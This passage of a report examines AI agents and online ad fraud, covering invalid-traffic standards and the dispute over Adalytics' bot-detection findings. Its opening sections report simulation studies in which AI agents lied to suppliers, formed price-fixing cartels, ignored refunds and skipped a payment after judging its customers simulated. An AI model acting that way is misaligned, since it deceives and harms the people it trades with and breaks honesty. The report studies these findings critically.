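Newer models have not become steadily more honest. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in three earlier Claude models. The deception returned two weeks later with Fable 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes Opus 5 breaking truces and ignoring refunds while setting a record score. Opus 5.5 then stopped joining price agreements but kept lying to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to a supplier. A company that approves one version of an agent would need to test the next one too.

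Four to six Arena games per model is a small sample. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as large.

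### What a simulation can say about real business

The vending tests encourage misconduct in ways that a real employer might avoid. They score agents only on money. For Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena instructions also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model (the developer's own report on how it tested the model). An agent instructed to negotiate honestly might behave better, though plenty of businesses would happily give an agent a profit target and little else.

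Models may also behave differently because they detect that nobody in the simulation is real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This makes the results harder to apply to live trading, but the same behaviour could occur there. An agent that deals all day with other software will rarely see evidence of a person, and it could wrongly conclude that a real shop is a test.

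Real-world deployments are small and have people available to help. By August 2025, agents ran seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs staff could help with orders and restocking for a fee. These deployments show that agents can do the job, but they don't establish how often agents lie to ordinary suppliers.

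Tests outside the vending simulation suggest that the problem also occurs elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models assisted fraud, sabotaged code or mislabelled data. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) examines agent-run simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose, and agents in financial distress often chose harmful ones. The researchers repeated their experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models. They had altered or selected two of these to lack the usual safety refusals, so the results from those two are weak evidence about ordinary commercial agents.

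### Would an agent commit ad fraud without being asked?

None of these studies documents a general-purpose agent committing ad fraud on its own initiative, but they were not designed to look for it. No agent in the hotel or newspaper tests earned money from the ads it clicked, and no agent in the vending tests had ad space to sell. In the known schemes that used AI, such as the one involving H96 television boxes, people built the operation and set the software to find and click the ads.

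The closest evidence is mixed. Opus 5.5 lied to save 35 cents per soda, which suggests that some agents would exaggerate an audience if they were paid for it. But Fable 5, which lied and colluded, refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect, not necessarily the most harmful. If so, fake ad views would be a worrying case, because a single one is almost impossible to notice. It is equally possible that the model had learned to associate the word "insurance" with fraud.

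A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could give an agent a browser and a small simulated recipe website, pay it per ad impression, and see whether it writes better recipes or starts loading its own pages. They would need to vary the instructions, since an agent told only to maximise ad revenue may not understand that automated views are forbidden.

### Honest agents in the wrong column

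An AI agent can cause trouble for a publisher even if it doesn't lie, isn't misled and earns nothing from ads. An ad buyer stopped spending at the news site Salon after visits by AI agents set off an invalid-traffic alarm. No person was looking at those pages, but the buyer would have been wrong to conclude that Salon had bought or invented an audience, as Methbot's operators did.

Such a misunderstanding can cost the site far more than the visits are worth. Suppose the cooking site sells the cookware company a million impressions a month for $5,800. If agents account for 2% of the impressions, removing those impressions from the bill costs the site $116. If the company sees the 2%, suspects fraud and leaves, the site loses the full $5,800. The site did not invite the agents and may have no way to show whom they were working for.

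The advertiser could also lose if a filter treated every automated click as worthless. In Stöckl and Nitu's hotel experiment, most of the agents' banner clicks ended in a booking, so such a filter would have hidden paying customers from the advertiser. But the advertiser has a fair complaint if it paid for a display ad meant for people and an agent ignored it. The value of an agent's visit depends on what the advertiser was paying for, and a single column for invalid traffic cannot record that.

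It is hard to say how common these visits are. HUMAN Security and DataDome, another bot-detection company, publish counts of AI agent traffic, but both benefit from high counts. Each also sees only the traffic on its own network, so neither count represents the whole web. Sites that pay for bot detection probably attract more bots than average.

The counts also depend on what the firm can recognise. An agent that identifies itself is easy to count, but one that works through its user's ordinary browser may look like the user. Crawlers that collect pages for AI companies may be counted together with shopping agents, though only the shopping agents might buy something. A rapid increase can reflect more agents, more crawling or better detection, and a publisher in Salon's position would need to know which.

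## Filtering traffic by lists and by behaviour

The advertiser that left Salon acted on a report from IAS, which sorts traffic into categories that the Media Rating Council defined. The council issued the first version of its invalid-traffic standard in October 2015 and made compliance a condition of accreditation for every company that measures digital ads (Media Rating Council, 2015). It expanded the standard in June 2020, and *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) added rules on privacy, misrepresented ad space and websites with a high share of invalid traffic.

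The standard divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic (GIVT), while sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) takes deeper analysis to detect. The categories don't depend on intent, so a search engine's crawler and a crude click bot can both be GIVT, even though only the click bot was built to take advertisers' money.

### The routine checks

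Every accredited firm must check for GIVT and remove it. The council wants these checks to be uniform so that two firms counting the same campaign reach similar totals. The checks use shared lists, such as the International Spiders and Bots List, and simple rules about what a visitor's software does. The last column of the table below gives examples of AI agents that could fail each check.

| Routine check | What the firm removes | An AI agent that could fail it |
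|---|---|---|
| Known bots | Visitors that identify themselves as a listed bot | One that declares itself |
| Data-center addresses | Visitors from addresses that consistently send invalid traffic | One that runs on rented servers |
| Browser name | Visitors whose user-agent string names no known browser | One that uses a new name |
| Activity | Actions that are too fast or too repetitive | One that compares 50 saucepans in a minute |
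| Display | Sessions on software that cannot show images | One that reads only the page's code |
| Pre-loaded pages | Ads that a browser loaded in advance and no valid user opened | Probably none |
| Ad size | Ads delivered at a size of zero or one pixel | None, since the publisher sets the size |

The Media Rating Council requires firms, at a minimum, to filter the data center addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that consistently send invalid traffic, without filtering out real people whose connections pass through a data center. Several of these checks compare something the visitor sends with a list, so they are easy to run, but a bot can pass them by giving a false browser name and connecting through a household address, as bots did in 3ve and other schemes.

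### Deeper analysis

A firm looking for SIVT has to combine several kinds of evidence, because each record may look normal by itself. The council's examples include infected computers, ads hidden behind other ads, false site names, and click farms, where organisers direct real people to click. Almost all the schemes described earlier belong in this category.

Firms must look for SIVT if they report who the audience was or whether ads led to sales. The council strongly encourages firms that only count impressions and clicks to look for it too, but doesn't require it. An advertiser could therefore buy an accredited count of impressions that still included much of the traffic from a scheme like 3ve.

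In the 2024 update, Ivie and colleagues addressed domain spoofing by telling firms with reliable information from the auction to compare the site named there with the site where the ad appeared. A spelling mistake or a properly disclosed referral is not fraud, but an unexplained switch to a very different site counts as SIVT. The comparison should catch a seller who names a newspaper in the auction but shows the ad elsewhere. It is weaker against 3ve's method, because the infected computers loaded counterfeit pages under the same false names that the sellers had given.

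Firms may use machine learning to find SIVT, but they must test each model on data it was not trained on. The council recommends that people review difficult cases, and it expects firms to use the reviewers' findings to update the model at least several times a year. A firm can correct its figures up to 14 days after a campaign ends, which allows time for slow investigations. When a firm develops a new filter, it must check at least the previous 14 days of traffic if it still has the data. Once the industry can turn a sophisticated technique into a list or a fixed rule, the council may move that kind of traffic into the general category.

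### Why the council is wary of blocking

Pre-bid filtering removes suspect traffic before anyone buys the ad, which may save money. The council permits it but requires post-bid filtering, in which the ad runs and the firm later removes the impression from the count. *Front-End Invalid Traffic Filtration* (Ivie, Gunzerath and Pinelli, 2017) explains that blocking can reveal how a filter works.

Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 bid requests from addresses at one hosting company and 10,000 otherwise identical requests from another. If the first batch attracts far fewer bids, the filter has probably listed the first company, and the fraudster can move all the traffic to the second. 3ve's operators did something similar when they checked millions of addresses against security companies' blocklists. With post-bid filtering, both batches receive ads, and the fraudster has to rely on payment figures,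 which arrive later and are less detailed.

Post-bid filtering can also use better evidence, because measurement code can examine the browser and its behaviour once the ad has loaded. Before the auction, a firm mostly estimates from past traffic whether a request is likely to be invalid. The council believes that combining pre-bid and post-bid filtering can be particularly effective. It also describes a compromise in which a firm decides before the auction that a visitor is invalid, but lets the ad run and discards the impression afterwards.

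Google's *Filtering invalid traffic to ensure quality* describes pre-bid and post-bid removal, and says that the visitor's browser gets no sign that Google has flagged it. But a publisher can see how many bids it receives, so pre-bid removal probably can't be completely invisible.

The need for secrecy also affects how firms treat their own customers. The Media Rating Council tells them to consider whether a prospective client wants the results in order to evade detection, and to be wary of one that keeps asking for tests without signing a contract. Firms must disguise and vary their detection code where possible. They generally report SIVT only as a total for each campaign, because a fraudster who could match verdicts to individual impressions would soon work out the detection rules.

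This secrecy harms honest publishers, because a site that loses revenue to a filter may never learn which of its visitors looked suspicious. Under the standard, a publisher can first object informally, then file a formal request with records of the disputed traffic. The council suggests a 30-day timetable for formal requests. If the firm and the publisher still disagree, the council can mediate, but its opinion is not binding. The firm can also decline to take part if it records its reasons.

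Auditors can inspect the secret methods, but most advertisers have to trust the result, and that trust is not always justified. The research firm Adalytics examined records and found signs that advertisers had paid for ads served to declared bots in known data centers, which are among the easiest cases to detect.

A shop that deals with AI agents would find it harder to keep its filter secret. It cannot pretend to accept an order and quietly cancel it two weeks later, so an agent learns at once whether its order has been accepted. A dishonest operator could try many small variations until one worked. The shop could accept cheap, refundable orders from doubtful agents and check expensive ones more carefully, which would at least limit what the operator could gain from each test.

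### The decision rate

A filter needs information about a visit, and sometimes the information never arrives. Since 2020 the council has required firms to report how often they had enough to reach a verdict:

**Decision rate = impressions with enough information for a verdict ÷ all impressions the firm intended to measure**

In the council's example, a campaign has 100 impressions. The firm receives full information on 80, partial but sufficient information on 5, partial but insufficient information on another 5, and no information on the last 10. It can therefore judge 85 of the 100, a decision rate of 85%. The other 15 are unknown.

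The firm may not assume that those 15 are either valid or invalid. The operators of 3ve stopped White Ops' detection code from loading on many pages, which would be an easy way to pass if firms counted every unmeasured impression as genuine. If the firm counted them all as invalid, it would discard real people whose browsers withhold information to protect privacy.

Suppose the firm finds 5 invalid impressions among the 85. It would report an invalid rate of 5 ÷ 85, or 5.9%. The true rate for the whole campaign could be from 5%, if all 15 unknown impressions were genuine, to 20%, if none were. An advertiser who sees only the 5.9% cannot tell how wide that range is.

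Ivie and colleagues made the measure more informative in 2024. Firms must now break down their decision rates by source and reason, and separate out the impressions they could not judge because of privacy restrictions. If a firm has good evidence that someone withheld information to avoid detection, it should count the traffic as invalid. Firms should show the rates only to customers they have vetted, since a fraudster could use a low rate to find the traffic the filter is least able to judge.

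A business that uses AI agents could adopt the same measure. It might log that it checked 85 of an agent's 100 statements to suppliers against its records and found 5 false. A manager who overlooked the 15 unchecked statements might think the agent was honest 94% of the time.

### More agents, the same amount of fraud

A filter can become a worse guide to fraud even if neither the filter nor the fraudsters change. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. A shop receives 98,000 visits from people and 2,000 from fraudulent bots. Its filter flags 90% of the fraudulent visits and 1% of the human ones. It also flags half of the visits from legitimate AI agents, because they behave like automated software. If *A* is the number of agent visits, the share of flagged visits that are truly fraudulent is

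1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 980 + 0.5*A*)

| Legitimate agent visits | Flagged visits | Flagged share of all visits | Fraudulent share of flagged visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,780 | 2.8% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3,280 | 3.2% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 5,280 | 5.0% | 34% |
| 20,000 | 12,780 | 10.7% | 14% |

The shop gets 2,000 fraudulent visits in every row. A manager who watched only the third column would think that fraud had almost quadrupled, and might block the flagged visitors even though most of them were now customers' agents.

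An ad measurement firm might not regard those extra flags as mistakes, because the agents are automated and the firm can correctly call them invalid under the present standard. It is a mistake, though, to read the total for invalid traffic as a measure of fraud.

Making the filter more lenient towards agents would help customers, but fraudsters could then imitate agents. Handling agents that identify themselves reliably as a separate group would be safer. If 80% of the 20,000 agent visits were handled this way, the fraudulent share of the remaining flags would rise from 14% to 38%. The shop would still need to make sure that nobody was impersonating a trusted agent.

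### Why published rates disagree

Companies that measure invalid traffic report rates from less than 1% to almost a quarter. The figures below come from companies with something to sell, except for Mike Ryan's analysis, which used Google's classification of clicks.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Invalid share | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify | Campaigns it monitored in North America in 2025 | 0.6%, fraud and SIVT only | Sells ad verification |
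| Google | Impressions bought through one of its ad-buying platforms, 2025 | Under 1% | Sells ads and buying software |
| IAS | Traffic it measured worldwide in mid-2026 | 1.1–1.2% | Sells ad verification |
| Lunio | 2.7 billion clicks on six ad platforms, 2024–25 | 8.5% | Sells protection against invalid clicks |
| Ryan, using Google's metrics | Clicks on shops' ads in Google's Display Network, late 2025 | Nearly 20% | Google classified the clicks and sells the ads |

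The DoubleVerify and IAS figures appear in PPC Land's overview. Google's figure comes from AdExchanger's *Google Doesn’t Expect Online Bot Traffic To Double By Mid-July* (2025), and Lunio published its own average.

Much of the difference arises because some rates are based on clicks and others on impressions. PPC Land (2026) reported DoubleVerify's finding that AI bots produced up to ten times as many clicks as people in some unprotected campaigns. Suppose bots account for 1,000 of a campaign's 100,000 impressions and click on 5% of the ads they load, while people click on 0.5%. Bots then make up 1% of the impressions but produce 50 of the 545 clicks, or about 9%. A verification firm that counts impressions and a click-protection company that counts clicks could therefore correctly report very different rates for the same campaign.

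Ryan's analysis supports this explanation, because its high rates come from a company with no obvious reason to exaggerate them. The analysis covered more than 550 million clicks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026). According to a summary titled *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks*, most of the invalid clicks on the Display Network were harmless or accidental. On Google's search partner sites, just over 10% of clicks were invalid, and most of those were probably malicious. The network with the higher rate of invalid clicks therefore did not necessarily have more fraud.

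Protection also lowers the rates that verification firms report. Their clients have often paid to avoid suspect traffic, so the campaigns these firms measure are cleaner than the market as a whole. DoubleVerify reports much higher figures for unprotected campaigns. It estimates that fraud on internet-connected televisions can cost unprotected advertisers about $1.8 million per billion impressions, or $1.80 per thousand. If the ads cost $20 per thousand, that would be 9% of spending. DoubleVerify sells protection, so it benefits from this contrast, and clients who buy protection may differ from other advertisers in other ways.

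Lunio defines invalid traffic more broadly than a fraud investigator would, including accidental clicks and anything else without "real intent", which is hard to judge from a click. Its rates also vary greatly by platform. MediaPost's *Ad Spend Wasted On Invalid Traffic Reaches $63B* gives 24.2% for TikTok. The headline's $63 billion is almost exactly 8.51% of the $740 billion that Lunio expected advertisers to spend online in 2025. If Lunio calculated it that way, it applied a rate measured on clicks to all digital advertising, including the large part that advertisers buy by the impression.

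Changes in reported invalid traffic can mislead as well. In 2025 Google expected the number of invalid impressions reported by its Display & Video 360 platform to double, perhaps from three per thousand to six. A spokesperson told AdExchanger that the company was switching to a different set of records, which contained more duplicates for its filters to remove. During the 2026 World Cup, the rate of invalid traffic measured by IAS fell slightly, from 1.20% before the tournament to 1.13%. IAS reported this as about 30% above its forecast, because it had expected the rate to fall to 0.88%.

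### What Google's 40% measures

Google's best-known claim about AI detection should also be read with care. *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) reported that new tools, including large language models, had reduced invalid traffic from "deceptive or disruptive ad serving practices" by 40%. The models help Google analyse the content of apps and websites, where the ads appear, and how users interact with them, which could help it find pages that hide ads or trick visitors into clicking.

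The 40% therefore applies to one kind of invalid traffic. If that kind made up a tenth of the total, a 40% cut would reduce the total by 4%. Bjorke does not give the actual share or the number of invalid impressions before and after. The 40% figure comes from Google's internal data for December 2023 to October 2024, with no comparison group to show what would have happened without the new tools. Some of the publishers Google removed may have moved to other ad networks.

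Still, the method seems well suited to language models. A person can often see that a page exists only to collect clicks, but nobody can read every page where Google places ads. A language model can read far more of them, and it doesn't have to decide whether each visitor is human, which is becoming harder to do and, for some purposes, less useful.

### An agent with a real customer

Verification firms mostly put AI agents into the existing categories. HUMAN Security treats declared agents as ordinary crawlers, and Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that IAS and DoubleVerify counted agents as GIVT. IAS stressed that this label does not mean fraud, but Salon still lost its contract.

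The GIVT label suits a crawler that copies recipes to train an AI model, since the crawler will never buy anything, but it suits an agent shopping for a real customer much less well. The standard has no category for a visitor that is neither a person nor a fraud.

An agent that works inside its user's own browser is even harder to classify. Its address, cookies and device all belong to a real person, who may read one page and let the agent handle the next. The council already tells firms to preserve genuine activity when a person and an unwanted program share a computer, but it wrote that guidance for infected machines rather than for agents working for their owners.

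The present rules also reward the wrong behaviour. If an agent identifies itself at the cooking site, the verification firm removes its visit and the site earns nothing from the ad, but the site gets paid if the agent passes as an ordinary browser. Publishers do have reasons other than ad revenue to want agents to identify themselves.

DoubleVerify has proposed counting some agents as a valid audience. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* (2025) describes a service that would separate acceptable agents from malicious ones. Gilit Saporta, who leads the company's fraud lab, gave the example of asking an AI browser to find peach-scented hair products for a son. The browser may load ads that no person sees, and DoubleVerify thinks those could still be valid impressions.

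DoubleVerify would earn money from certifying AI agents, and publishers would have more impressions to sell. The benefit to advertisers that want people to see their products is less clear.

If firms reported agents on a separate line, each advertiser could decide whether to pay for them. The Media Rating Council already encourages firms to list some bots separately within GIVT, so that they do not count against the site. These are bots that visit with the publisher's permission, for example to check that a page is suitable for ads. If IAS had listed agents in the same way, Salon's buyer could have declined to pay for their visits and kept advertising to the site's human readers. Separate reporting would work only for agents that a firm could recognise.

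For now, agents seem to be a small part of the advertising problem. HUMAN sees tens of millions of AI-related bid requests a week, according to *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026), whereas the NewsJunkie scheme alone reached two billion a day at its peak. STEP Network (2026), an ad network that wants the industry to change how it settles payments, also believes undeclared agents account for a minority of impressions on the open web. Online shops may face more AI traffic. Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) put AI bots at 47.9% of the commerce traffic on its network in December 2025. Akamai sells protection against bots, and its figure does not show how many of these bots were shopping on someone's behalf.

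The council has identified the problem but not yet resolved it. Its July 2026 guidance explains how seven existing sets of rules apply to AI in measurement, using nine principles that auditors already follow. One principle is that a model's results should be explainable. Another is security, which includes hiding detection methods from people who might copy or evade them. A firm that uses AI to find fraud will have to satisfy both, probably by telling its auditors more than it tells its customers.

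The Media Rating Council mainly lists questions about agents to settle later. One is the grey area of "human-involved" exposure, which it also calls "agentic validity". It expects more crawlers to falsify their names, and worries that AI companies' scraping will give honest publishers bad scores.

In July the council planned to finish its new AI standards by early 2027. Now only the first draft is due by then, and Rijo reported that a second would follow by the middle of that year. Until the council decides, one verification firm can remove a shopping agent's visit from the count while another certifies the same visit as valid.

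## Testing the filters with traffic of known origin

Published rates of invalid traffic include only the traffic a filter recognised, not what it missed. An outsider can measure what the filter misses by sending automated visits, or finding records of visits known to be automated, and checking how the filter labelled them. If it labelled 170 of a bot's 1,000 visits as human, it missed 17% of them.

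The result applies only to the bots in the test. It does not measure how common those bots are, or how often the filter mistakes a person for a bot. A filter that rejected every visitor would miss no bots, so a full test also needs visits known to come from people.

### Nonsense ads and purchased bots

*Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (2012), a study of ten ad networks by Dave, Guha and Zhang, used an early version of this method. They bought "bluff ads", whose text should have interested nobody, and ran them alongside ordinary ads. By comparing the two, they could estimate how many clicks on the ordinary ads came without real interest.

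Suppose the cookware company's real ad attracts 100 clicks, and a nonsense ad shown equally often in the same places attracts 30. A rough estimate is that 30 of the clicks on the real ad were also accidental or false. The estimate will be too high if people click on the nonsense ad out of curiosity, and too low if bots click more often on ads that look normal.

The fraud researcher Shailin Dhar tested the verification firms more directly in 2016. He bought a website, filled it with stolen content, installed several firms' detection code and paid a dubious supplier to send bots. By Dhar's account, IAS recognised only 17% of the bot visits, and the supplier told him that it usually caught about 5%.

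Dhar's traffic came from someone who made a living by evading filters, so the test was hard and its results can't be applied to bots in general. The test also required paying a fraudster. Later testers found a cheaper source of bots that had nothing to do with fraud.

### What Adalytics did

Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a 240-page report published on 28 March 2025, drew on visits that three web crawlers had already made and recorded. None of the crawlers was built to earn ad revenue. Their records spanned more than seven years and covered over two million websites.

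| Crawler | Purpose | How it names itself | Where it connects from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Studies how websites are built | As a bot that has been on the industry's list since 2013 | Google's data centers |
| URLScan.io | Checks websites for security threats | Usually as an ordinary browser | Data centers and sometimes household addresses |
| Unnamed company's crawler | Undisclosed, but not ad fraud | As an ordinary browser | Data centers and sometimes household addresses |

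The crawlers had saved the messages that passed between each page and outside servers. On some sites these included results from an IAS tool that publishers use to check whether a visitor looks like a bot. According to IAS's guide, the tool returns "fr=true" for invalid traffic and "fr=false" otherwise. Adalytics could therefore see how the tool had labelled visitors that were known to be bots.

In Adalytics' sample, the tool labelled URLScan.io's bot as valid 77% of the time. For HTTP Archive's bot, which identifies itself as a bot on every visit, the figure was 17% in the report's summary and 16% in its detailed results. On The Washington Post's site, the tool labelled HTTP Archive's bot as valid in 22 of the 32 months from January 2022 to August 2024.

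Some visits received both labels. When URLScan.io's bot loaded a Reuters page in May 2024, the tool returned 17 verdicts, nine of them "invalid" and eight "valid". The error rate for such visits depends on how they are counted. This one would be a miss if any "valid" label counted as a miss, but a correct detection if the majority label decided.

Adalytics also looked for signs that advertisers had paid to avoid bots. When a US Navy recruiting ad reached URLScan.io's bot on msn.com, the buying platform's code contained the phrase "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance". Adalytics read this as a possible sign that the Navy was paying for DoubleVerify's pre-bid filter.

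In another case, the tool correctly labelled a visitor to Tripadvisor's Singapore site as a bot, but the bot still received an ad for Air New Zealand. A test that recorded only whether the ad appeared would have counted this as a detection failure, even though the failure came after detection.

Some publishers did block bots that identified themselves. Adalytics set an ordinary browser to send HTTP Archive's user-agent string and visited several news sites. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal blocked the browser, while The Washington Post showed it an ad for Google's Gemini. DoubleVerify (2025) later pointed out that one of the publishers Adalytics had singled out for blocking HTTP Archive did not block URLScan.io. Blocking a bot that identifies itself is much easier than recognising one that imitates a human visitor.

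### Ads served and ads billed

The verification firms' main defence was that advertisers do not necessarily pay for ads that reach bots. The Media Rating Council, which requires only post-bid filtering, suggested that in many of Adalytics' examples, platforms might have served the ads to visitors they had already identified as bots. Google told AdExchanger that it sometimes does this deliberately, to avoid alerting fraudsters or to collect more evidence.

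This is a good answer to the screenshots of ads on pages that bots visited, because a screenshot cannot show whether the advertiser ended up paying for the ad. But Adalytics also wrote that log files and invoices from large advertisers "suggested" that platforms had billed them for ads served to declared bots. Those records came from private work for clients, so outsiders cannot tell how many ads they covered or whether the advertisers later got their money back.

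The Media Rating Council cannot settle the question because its audits do not cover billing. It also did not test each of Adalytics' examples. Its auditors check whether firms apply the bot list to real traffic. These checks give reasonable assurance about the system as a whole but do not explain individual errors.

Advertisers may also have paid for the filter itself. Buyers told AdExchanger that they pay a small fee on each impression for pre-bid filtering, and some spend millions of dollars a year on it. A refund for the ad would not necessarily cover that fee. DoubleVerify replied that its filter also removes more sophisticated fraud and unsuitable pages, so the fee is not wasted if the filter misses a few bots.

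Simple bots may cost advertisers little. DoubleVerify estimated that fewer than 0.3% of impressions involve general invalid traffic that gets past pre-bid filtering for technical reasons. For an advertiser that spends $1 million and pays the same price for every ad, that is less than $3,000, before any deductions for invalid traffic. The estimate should be fairly reliable for bots that announce themselves, but it is less useful for disguised bots, because DoubleVerify can count only those it eventually recognises.

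### Which bots declared themselves

Adalytics called its report the largest analysis of declared bot traffic in advertising. DoubleVerify's strongest objection was that more than 90% of the report's published examples involved URLScan.io, a bot that is not on the industry's list and does not identify itself by default. URLScan.io's chief executive said that having the bot identify itself "would defeat the purpose of the tool."

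Adalytics acknowledged in its methods section that URLScan.io often presents itself as a normal browser, but the report's emphasis on declared bots misled readers, and AdExchanger had to correct its article on this point. The 77% figure therefore measures how often the IAS tool missed a disguised bot. That is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the tool failed an easy check. The 16% or 17% figure is better evidence of such a failure, because HTTP Archive's bot does declare itself.

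Integral Ad Science responded to the claims about its labels by saying that it classified URLScan.io's impressions as general or sophisticated invalid traffic, or as "Reduced Value Inventory", a category for impressions that may be against the advertiser's interests. The company added that URLScan.io keeps changing addresses, and that it waits for enough suspicious impressions before confirming fraud so that it does not flag real people.

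That could explain many of the "valid" labels for URLScan.io, since a bot might load several pages from each new address before reaching the threshold. It is a weaker explanation for HTTP Archive, whose user-agent string contains the same identifying code wherever it connects from. IAS said only that it had flagged HTTP Archive's traffic as general invalid traffic. Adalytics' data show that it usually did, but IAS did not explain the remaining 16%.

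IAS also argued that outsiders cannot read its final verdicts from the labels in a page's code. Integral Ad Science's *IAS’s Multi-Tiered Approach to Combatting Ad Fraud* (2025) added that Adalytics had examined the publishers' tag, which does not block ads, instead of the advertisers' tag. The Media Rating Council had not audited or accredited this publisher tool. A wrong label from the tool does not prove an advertiser received a wrong count, but it matters to a publisher that pays for the tool and uses its results.

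### The examples DoubleVerify checked

DoubleVerify reviewed the 115 examples in the report that supposedly involved its services. It found no sign of its measurement in 62 of them. It matched 43 to its records and said it had invalidated the impressions in all 43 after the ads ran. The other ten were too old to check.

The 43 matches are useful evidence that DoubleVerify's post-bid filter can catch URLScan.io's bot, but DoubleVerify was checking its own filter, and the examples were not a random sample. Even with a random sample, 43 catches and no misses would not rule out an error rate of about 7%. A common rule of thumb is that when a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

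An unnamed publisher told AdExchanger that, in its own analysis, DoubleVerify's tool for publishers had labelled URLScan.io's bot as human 21% of the time. That differs from DoubleVerify's result, but both could be true because DoubleVerify's review covered its service for advertisers. The Media Rating Council had not accredited the publisher tool either. Nobody outside the two companies can check the publisher's analysis.

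To explain why its pre-bid filter had not stopped some of the ads, DoubleVerify also said that all 27 examples from 2024 involved test campaigns or campaigns in which someone had turned the filter off. It added that "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance" was the buying platform's code, and that the phrase had appeared in at least one case where the advertiser had not enabled the filter. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that an advertiser was using the filter, and weaker evidence that the filter failed.

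### Why a simple check might fail

If an IAS tool did miss a bot that announced itself, there are several possible reasons. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* collected explanations from more than a dozen people in the industry. One was that buying platforms might not pass the user-agent string to the verification firm before the auction. This could explain why an ad reached a bot, but not why code running on the page, which receives the string directly, labelled the bot as human.

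Outdated records of where IP addresses are located may explain some errors. URLScan.io's bot once visited a Dominican cooking site from a data center in Australia and received a Hershey's ad aimed at Wilmington, Delaware. The bot's IP address had last belonged to a US location nearly three years earlier.

An anonymous former IAS employee said that the company ran its detection code on only half of all impressions, but AdExchanger did not confirm this. The Media Rating Council said that none of the invalid-traffic services it audits uses sampling. Both statements could be true, because the council did not audit the publisher tool.

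### What the evidence settles

| Disputed point | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did platforms serve ads to declared bots? | Yes. The crawler recorded the ads, and a buyer's log files showed the same bot. |
| Did URLScan.io's bot declare itself? | Usually not, so the 77% does not measure a failure to spot declared bots. |
| Did the IAS publisher tool return "valid" labels for known bots? | Yes, but IAS disputes that these were its final verdicts. |
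| Did advertisers pay for the ads? | Unsettled. Adalytics saw invoices that suggested so, but they are private. |
| How common are these errors across all advertising? | Unknown. Adalytics did not choose its examples to represent the market. |

Adalytics warned readers not to draw conclusions about fault, intent or the scale of the problem. The warning was fair, but it came at the end of a very long document that named thousands of brands, and many readers will have remembered the brands rather than the warning.

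The test would have shown more if Adalytics had asked the firms for their final verdicts on a list of visits before publishing, or if the firms had released those verdicts for HTTP Archive once they saw the results. The Media Rating Council believed that the firms probably had this information and encouraged them to share it with clients, and perhaps with the public.

### Lawsuits, official inquiries and changes of practice

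On the day the report came out, US Senator Mark Warner asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. One of his questions was whether verification firms receive the user-agent string during live auctions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). An answer would help explain why ads reached bots that had identified themselves.

Investors then filed a class action against DoubleVerify on 22 May 2025 (Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, 2025). The *DoubleVerify Holdings Inc Complaint* alleges that the firm "systematically overbilled its customers" for ads served to declared bots. A separate shareholder suit repeated the allegation in December. According to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*, that complaint cites Adalytics and The Wall Street Journal, so it doesn't independently confirm what Adalytics found.

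DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in turn, for defamation, false advertising and other claims. In April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang allowed most of the case to proceed. He found it plausible that the report falsely implied that DoubleVerify's filter was ineffective and that customers paid for ads shown to bots as a result. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* explains that he had to treat DoubleVerify's allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling does not decide whose account is correct.

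The judge was not entirely persuaded by DoubleVerify's explanation that some customers leave its pre-bid filter off. The company had not alleged that any material number of customers do so (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). If the case continues, each side may have to produce the records missing from the public argument, including invoices and impression-level verdicts.

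The Media Rating Council said in its April 2025 reply that it planned to include some of Adalytics' observations in its required testing, and that IAS would submit its pre-bid detection for audit that year. The council also thought it very likely that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic goes undetected, even by accredited firms.

BidSwitch, an ad exchange owned by the advertising company Criteo, went further in September 2026 and made Adalytics a partner. *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free, optional service for sellers on the exchange, in addition to its existing filters. Adalytics looks for unusual trading, and BidSwitch reviews the findings before passing on recommendations. That review could correct mistakes like the confusion over URLScan.io, but it also lets BidSwitch, which earns money from sellers,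 control what they learn about their own traffic. BidSwitch has not said what the service will measure or when it will start.

### DataDome's test of 21,491 websites

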